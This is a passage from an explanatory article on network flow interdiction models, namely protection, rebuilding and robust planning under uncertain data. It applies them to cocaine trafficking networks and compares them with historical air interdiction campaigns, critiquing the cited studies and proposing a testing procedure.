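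The flow player can find the best flow in polynomial time by solving a linear program for each possible choice of the most expensive arc at which the thief steals, then keeping the best result. The problem of buying protection from scratch with a limited budget can also be solved in polynomial time, but Matuschke and colleagues prove that improving existing protection is hard even to approximate.

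### Protecting arcs before the attack

In a defender-attacker-defender model, also called a fortification game, the flow player first protects some arcs, the interdictor then attacks unprotected ones, and the flow player routes flow through the remaining arcs.

In Network One with one attack, protecting the arc of capacity 10 raises the remaining flow from 5 to 8. Protecting one or two more arcs does not increase the flow further, because the interdictor can still remove an arc into t. Protecting the arc of capacity 10 and all three arcs into t raises the flow to 10.

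Let wₖ = 1 if the flow player protects arc k. The problem is

maximise over w the minimum over x of the maximum over y of v,

where xₖ ≤ 1 − wₖ, so that the interdictor can't remove a protected arc. Replacing the flow problem with its dual merges the two inner levels into Wood's program. To reach a single level, we would also have to turn that program into a maximisation. Linear-programming duality can't do this exactly because the removal decisions are whole numbers.

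Ignoring that restriction can make a worthless protection look useful. In Network Two with one visible attack, protecting an arc out of s changes nothing, since the interdictor can still leave a maximum flow of 8 by removing another arc. In the relaxed model, however, the protection raises the remaining flow from 6 to 8. That rise would be real if the interdictor had to hide the attack, because protecting one arc out of s would prevent the interdictor from choosing between the two by coin toss.

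Solvers can instead build up a list of attacks.

1. A master problem chooses the protections that leave the most flow against the attacks on the list. Its value is an upper bound, because the list may omit the worst attack.
2. Wood's program finds the best attack on the unprotected arcs. The remaining flow is a lower bound on what the flow player can guarantee.
3. If the bounds differ, the new attack joins the list and the process repeats.

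In Network One, with one protection allowed, the first attack removes the arc of capacity 10. The master problem then protects that arc, and the next attack removes an arc into t, leaving a maximum flow of 8. No single protection stops both attacks, so the upper bound also falls to 8 and the search ends.

*Robust Network Enhancement* uses a similar method for a related problem. A network owner pays to upgrade components so that even the worst feasible structure, such as a spanning tree, which connects all the nodes without loops, reaches a target value. The master problem chooses the upgrades, and a second problem searches for a structure and a set of uncertain values that together miss the target.

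This second problem is the bottleneck because its objective multiplies the choice of structure by the uncertain values. Rewriting the products as linear constraints can produce fractional optimal solutions, even when ordinary linear programming could otherwise find the structure. The paper therefore replaces the possible combinations of values with a separate range for each value. The resulting plan is cautious, but if every value could be off by up to 10 percent, it costs no more than an exact plan for a target 10 percent higher. This saved time in experiments on spanning trees, but the paper does not test it on maximum flow.

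### Rebuilding after the attack

A flow player may also respond to an attack by opening new routes. Suppose the flow player in Network One can open a reserve arc of capacity 6 from s to m.

| Arc removed | Predicted flow without rebuilding | Flow after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| The arc of capacity 10 | 5 | 11 |
| An arc into t | 8 | 8 |

The standard plan removes the arc of capacity 10, which would reduce the flow by 7 units without rebuilding but reduces it by only 1 with rebuilding. Removing an arc into t is now better. Ignoring rebuilding can only make an attack look more effective than it is, because the flow player can leave a new arc unused.

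Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, explain which new arcs can't raise the flow after an attack. Given the minimum cut of the remaining network, a new arc can't raise the flow if it starts on the sink side or has both ends on the source side. Nor can an arc that crosses from the source side to the sink side if no more flow can get from the node it enters to the sink. In the example, the reserve arc can't raise the flow after the interdictor removes an arc into t, because both its ends are then on the source side.

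They apply the model to drug networks in a city, with suppliers at the top, then safe houses, dealers and users. Police remove people from the network, and anyone who has lost a contact can form a limited number of new links. Police can arrest someone higher up only after arresting some of that person's contacts in the tier below.

An arrest can even increase the flow. Suppose a dealer with plenty of supply has two customers, who buy 4 and 2 units. Police arrest the customer who buys 4, and the dealer finds a new one who buys 7. Sales rise from 6 to 9. This result depends on the assumption that dealers look for new customers only after losing one. A dealer who was already maximising sales would have recruited the third customer earlier.

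Kosmas and colleagues conclude that focusing on dealers and users will not reduce overall drug trafficking, because the minimum cut in such networks tends to lie between those two tiers. They say this mathematically confirms what criminologists have observed. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for rebuilding not to raise the flow, but it does not prove that rebuilding undoes the attack whenever those conditions fail. Their conclusion therefore also depends on how easily dealers and users can replace one another.

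Only the flow problem in this three-level model has an exact linear-programming dual, because each new link is a yes-or-no decision. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of rebuilding plans. Solving the master problem, which has a separate set of cut variables for each plan, gives the attack that leaves the least flow when the flow player can use any plan on the list. A second problem then finds the flow player's best rebuilding plan for that attack, and the algorithm adds this plan to the list.

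A rebuilding plan depends on who has lost a contact, so only part of it may be possible after a different attack. Yue and colleagues' earlier algorithm ignores such a plan. Kosmas and colleagues keep the part that is still possible, which gives tighter lower bounds. They tested both algorithms on five networks with 200 users each, using ten interdiction budgets and a two-hour limit.

| Algorithm | Solved without new recruits, out of 50 | Solved with new recruits, out of 50 |
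|---|---|---|
| Keeping the possible part of each plan | 50 | 47 |
| Ignoring partly impossible plans | 36 | 9 |

Keeping partial plans makes the master problem harder, so the earlier algorithm was usually faster when both needed about the same number of plans.

Police and traffickers may go through this cycle many times. Kosmas and colleagues note that multi-period models have often treated damage as permanent because the full exchange of attacks and repairs is hard to compute.

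Even simple repairs affect when the interdictor should attack. Suppose the interdictor gets one removal a month, which can be saved for later, and every removed arc reopens after a month. In Network Two, attacking every month leaves 8 units a month. Saving up to remove both arcs out of s every second month leaves 12 units one month and 0 the next, an average of 6. In Network One, attacking every month is better because it leaves 5 units a month, while saving up leaves an average of 6.

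### Choosing a model

| Order of events and information | Model | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| The interdictor removes arcs; the flow player sees the result and routes | Basic interdiction | Wood's integer program |
| The interdictor chooses at random; the flow player knows the probabilities but not the result, and fixes complete routes | Path-based randomised interdiction | Linear program for one removal; NP-hard for any fixed number above one |
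| The flow player fixes complete routes; the interdictor sees them and attacks | Maximum robust flow | The dual of the randomised problem, with the same value |
| The flow player plans an amount for each arc, the interdictor sees the plan and attacks, and the flow player redirects flow within those amounts | Adaptive maximum flow | Linear program for a fixed number of removals |
| Both players move at once and pay for what they do | Simultaneous game with costs | Minimum cut and cheapest maximum flow, for a class of networks |
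| The interdictor randomises without knowing the distribution of capacities; the flow player sees everything and routes | Distributionally robust interdiction | Branch and bound that adds plans as needed |
| The flow player protects arcs, the interdictor sees this and attacks, and the flow player routes | Defender-attacker-defender | A growing list of attacks |
| The interdictor attacks; the flow player sees the damage, rebuilds and routes | Interdiction with restructuring | A growing list of rebuilding plans |

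## Building the network from incomplete data and testing the plan

Every method described so far needs a list of nodes and arcs, and nobody has such a list for a smuggling network. Police may know roughly how much cocaine passes through a province but not which roads, rivers and airstrips carry it. Very different networks can produce the same provincial totals. In *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti generate many networks from the known totals for Central America and look for one plan that works well in all of them.

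### From regional totals to 230 networks

In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) built the baseline network for NarcoLogic, a computer simulation of cocaine trafficking. The network has 156 nodes and 1,006 arcs, with Colombia as the source and Mexico as the sink. The other nodes are places in six countries that seem suitable for smuggling, for example because they are remote or near a border.

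The evidence for the arcs is much weaker. Magliocca and colleagues linked Colombia to every node and every node to Mexico, then added links between nodes at random. In such a network, removing all but one of the intermediate nodes still leaves a route through the last one.

The traffic figures come from the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, a US government record of known drug shipments. Gupta and colleagues had figures for 22 regions, but their nodes lie in 45, so they estimated the rest by averaging neighbouring regions. Where the database covers several years, they used the highest figure. Trafficking moved south during the period, so the regions' peaks probably come from different years, and their total may exceed the traffic the area carried at any one time.

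Gupta and colleagues then build each candidate network as follows.

1. Remove every arc longer than a threshold between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, then put some back at random, with longer arcs less likely to return.
2. Add short arcs until every node can receive flow from the source, send it to the sink and has enough neighbours.
3. Give every arc a minimum flow, with some random variation.
4. Solve a linear program for arc flows that respect conservation and these minimums, and that keep the largest percentage error in any regional total as small as possible. The resulting flows become the arcs' capacities.

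The published formula for the probability of returning a long arc to the network cannot be right. It subtracts from 1 the ratio of the arc's length to that of the longest arc still in the network. Every removed arc is longer than that, so every probability would be negative. Dividing by the length of the longest arc in the original network would give values between 0 and 1.

Building one network for each combination of settings gives 16 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 2,560 networks. Gupta and colleagues keep the 230 whose average relative error, over the regions with data, is at most 0.5. This threshold is loose, since a network passes if its traffic is off by 50% in every region, or if it matches the data exactly in three of four regions and has three times the recorded traffic in the fourth.

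The filter also tends to select networks with the long arcs that Gupta and colleagues had considered doubtful. The median length threshold among the 230 networks is 1,900 kilometres, close to the maximum, so most of them keep nearly all of these arcs. Perhaps the extra arcs simply give the linear program more freedom to match the totals.

A good match is not independent evidence for a network either, because the linear program used the same totals to set the flows. A stricter check would be to build the networks without the figures for some regions, then compare the predictions with those figures. Magliocca and colleagues did something similar with NarcoLogic, comparing its predictions with records from some regions that they had not used to adjust the model.

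### Why recorded flow is a poor estimate of capacity

Setting each arc's capacity equal to its reconstructed flow leaves no arc with spare capacity, which can mislead an interdictor even when the flow figures are exactly right.

Suppose the arcs out of s in Network Two really have capacity 9 instead of 8, and the flow player sends 6 units on each. A planner who records these flows as capacities expects a remaining flow of 6 after removing an arc out of s and 8 after removing an arc into t, and so removes an arc out of s. The flow player then moves traffic to the surviving arc, and 9 units arrive instead of the 8 that would have arrived if the planner had removed an arc into t.

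Without spare capacity, detours are nearly impossible. If the network also has no loops, removing a node reduces the maximum flow by exactly the amount that passed through it. This follows from the cut that puts every node upstream of the removed one on the source side. No arc crosses this cut backwards, so its capacity equals the original flow, and removing the node takes away the capacity of the arcs leading into it. The best single target is then the node with the most flow through it, which the interdictor can find without an integer program.

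### One plan for each network and one for all

Gupta and colleagues first find the best set of nodes to remove from each of the 230 networks separately, then find a single robust plan that minimises the largest remaining flow across all of them. The robust program has the same form as the one that minimises the largest of several players' flows, with a network in place of each player. It has about 574,000 variables and 1.08 million constraints.

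In the separate plans, the first few removals reduce the flow steeply and later ones reduce it less. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a sign of critical bottlenecks. The pattern could also arise because some nodes carry far more traffic than others and the model allows few detours, so the first removals may reduce the real flow by less than the model predicts.

The best plans differ widely between networks when the budget is small. Gupta and colleagues measure this with Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes two plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Two plans of five nodes with two in common have a similarity of 2/8, or 0.25. The average similarity rises steadily with the budget, which they take as evidence that larger budgets reveal a stable set of critical nodes.

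Some of that rise is due to chance, because larger sets of nodes overlap more. Two random choices of 5 nodes from the 154 between source and sink have an expected similarity of about 0.02, while two random choices of 110 nodes have about 0.56. Some nodes appear in many of the best plans at many budgets, which is more convincing evidence for a stable core.

Low similarity does not necessarily make a plan risky, either. In Network Two, two interdictors who each remove a different arc have plans with a similarity of 0, yet both plans leave 8 units of flow. The planner needs to know how much extra flow gets through when a plan made for one network is used on another.

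At small budgets, the robust plan's results fall within the range of the best results for the separate networks, and Gupta and colleagues call it near-optimal. But a result within that range can still be far from the best for a particular network. For example, if the best plans for two networks leave 20 and 60 percent of the flow, a robust plan that leaves 55 and 60 percent is within the range, but it leaves almost three times as much flow as necessary in the first network. At large budgets, the robust plan does worse than the plans made for individual networks.

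The choice of networks also matters most when the budget is small. Gupta and colleagues recomputed the robust plan using the 865 networks admitted by an error threshold of 1, and again using all 2,560. On the original 230 networks, the original plan and the two new ones gave visibly different results with five removals and much closer results with 110. However, few police forces could make 110 removals, which would mean closing 70 percent of the places on the map.

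Gupta and colleagues had no reliable cost data, so they assumed that every node costs the same to remove. A remote airstrip may well need more people and aircraft than a checkpoint on a main road. If a plan removes five nodes at an assumed cost of 1 each, but two of them actually cost 3, the plan costs 9 instead of 5, and an interdictor with a budget of 5 can carry out only part of it.

### A testing procedure

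Gupta and colleagues leave two comparisons to future work, one with simpler methods and one with plans based on a single network. A planner can make both comparisons as part of the following procedure, which also works for the other interdiction models.

1. Recompute the remaining flow in every network with separate code, as for Wood's program. The test fails if any result differs from the reported value by more than rounding error.

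2. Report the optimality gap, the difference between the plan's remaining flow and the best lower bound. The test fails if the gap is larger than the difference the planner wants to act on. For example, if a sixth removal appears to lower the flow from 60 to 58 but each value could be 10 above the true optimum, the comparison says little about what the sixth removal is worth.

3. Vary the data, including the capacities, removal costs, arcs and error threshold. The test fails if a plausible change makes the plan much worse than an alternative. In Network One, removing the arc of capacity 10 is the best single attack as long as the other arc out of s has capacity below 8. The estimate for that arc is 5, so the plan survives any error of less than 60 percent.

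4. Test the plan on scenarios that played no part in choosing it. The test fails if much more flow gets through than in the planning scenarios.

5. Compare the plan with two simple ones that use the same budget, the greedy plan and a minimum-cut plan, which removes the largest arcs in the original minimum cut. The test fails if the more elaborate plan does no better than these on the unseen scenarios.

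The recomputation would reveal a problem in Gupta and colleagues' published program. The program counts an arc's capacity whenever its ends are on opposite sides of the cut, whichever way the arc points. Suppose the only arcs left after an attack run from s to a, from b to a and from b to t, each with capacity 1. Nothing can travel from s to t, because the middle arc points the wrong way, but the program reports a remaining flow of 1. This method is correct for two-way links, but the baseline network is directed. The error can only overstate the remaining flow, but that could change which nodes look best.

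A small optimality gap does not show that the data are accurate. Gupta and colleagues set their solver to stop within 0.01 percent of the optimum, but their networks may differ from the regional totals by an average of 50 percent.

For the unseen scenarios, the planner could hold back every network with a certain length threshold, or build the test networks from a later year's traffic. Setting aside 50 of the 230 networks at random is not enough, because they share their nodes, regional totals and method of construction with the rest. Chauhan's simulations used fresh random values from the same ranges he had used for planning, so they could not show whether the ranges were right.

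A simple plan is sometimes optimal, as the greedy plan is in Network One, but neither simple plan finds the best pair of removals when the arcs out of s in Network Two have capacity 9. Removing the busiest nodes would be another natural comparison for Gupta and colleagues' networks.

### Evidence from three wars

A plan can pass all five tests and still fail because every scenario makes the same wrong assumption, such as that the opponent never repairs anything. Past campaigns can reveal such errors. In *Air Interdiction*, Dews and Kozaczka (1981) drew lessons from the Second World War, Korea and Southeast Asia, and stressed the need for timely intelligence about how the enemy responds. Hayes (1988), a US Air Force officer, relies heavily on their work in his study, also titled *Air Interdiction*.

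According to Hayes, planners usually modelled the enemy's routes, computed their capacity and tried to reduce it below the enemy's needs, which is the target goal of maximum-flow interdiction. Citing Dews and Kozaczka, he says planners were too optimistic because they overestimated those needs and underestimated how well the enemy's supply system could adapt.

Operation Strangle, in Italy in 1944, shows both errors. Allied airmen hoped to force the German army to retreat by cutting off its supplies. They appear to have based their estimate of German needs on their own army's consumption. That estimate was far too high, yet it came to no more than 7 percent of the capacity of northern Italy's railways. The attacks reduced rail capacity by an average of 95 percent, but German records show that supplies never fell below the minimum the army required. Repair crews fixed most of the damage within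 48 hours, and trucks carried supplies when the railways closed.

In a model that reported only the percentage of capacity removed, this would look like a great success. The same caution applies to Gupta and colleagues' results, which give the remaining flow as a share of the original maximum. If the opponent needs only a small part of that maximum, a steep early drop in flow may achieve nothing.

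The Normandy campaign better supports choosing targets by cuts. Allied aircraft dropped more than 45,000 tons of bombs on the rail system, which was still working on 1 June 1944. With a tenth of that tonnage, they made all the bridges along the Seine unusable by D-Day, five days later. A line of river crossings is a cut, and concentrating on it worked far better than spreading the attack across the system. Waiting until just before the invasion also helped, because it left the Germans little time for repairs. The usual assumption that damage is permanent can therefore be reasonable over a few days but wrong over a few months.

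In Korea, more than half of the 740,000 combat sorties were for interdiction, yet the Communist forces met their daily needs and built up reserves near the front. In Vietnam, road closures usually lasted a day or less. The North Vietnamese sent extra supplies at the start of the route to allow for losses, and assigned between 300,000 and 500,000 people to repairs. Hayes considers this diversion of labour one of the campaign's main benefits, but a maximum-flow model would not measure it.

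He also warns against using expected values, because an enemy who finds a bridge still standing can rush everything across it.

These campaigns cannot show how well an optimised plan would have worked, because the planners did not have one. The campaigns also predate most precision weapons, which make it easier to destroy a bridge on the first attempt. But more accurate weapons would not solve the problems of the overestimated needs, the trucks or the stockpiles.

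### Evidence from cocaine routes

NarcoLogic runs in monthly steps from the early 2000s to 2014. Two trafficking organisations choose which places to use, and local traffickers decide how to divide each shipment among possible buyers. An interdiction force watches a limited number of links, favouring those where it has made large seizures. When an organisation's losses exceed a set limit, it starts using new places and sends shipments away from the dangerous ones. When losses are low, it concentrates on fewer places to raise its profits.

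With more interdiction capacity, the simulated force seized more cocaine, but the number of active places did not fall, and the total value of the seizures was not significantly higher than at baseline capacity. Traffickers moved shipments to new areas, then split them into smaller loads once seizures began there. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction is the reason trafficking is so widespread.

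Their best evidence comes from comparing the simulation with recorded flows. The simulation reproduced the southward shift of trafficking, and its volumes broadly matched the records in seven of the eight regions they analysed. A version without central coordination by the trafficking organisations did much worse.

This evidence supports modelling traffickers as people who respond to losses, but it cannot prove that interdiction caused the spread. Magliocca and colleagues programmed the simulated traffickers to open new places after heavy losses, so some of the spread is built into the model. They also took the total amount of cocaine entering the region from the database, so simulated interdiction could not deter anyone from sending it. Because law enforcement helps produce the database, recorded traffic may partly reflect where officers look.

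For maximum-flow interdiction, the simulation gives the most reason to doubt a fixed list of the routes in use. The simulated traffickers seek profit and keep other places in reserve, so their current flow is a poor guide to what they could send elsewhere after an attack. Models with rebuilding address part of this problem, but they require a list of possible new links. A planner could also test a plan by giving it to the simulated interdiction force, using the code in the Computational Model Library's *NarcoLogic*, and measuring how much cocaine still arrives after the traffickers adapt.

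A field test needs a better measure than seizures, which can rise while the same value of cocaine gets through. Before acting, the interdictor could record the maximum traffic the model allows in each region, including regions with no planned attacks. If traffic in one of those regions later exceeds its limit, either the model's capacities were too low or the traffickers have opened routes the network does not include.
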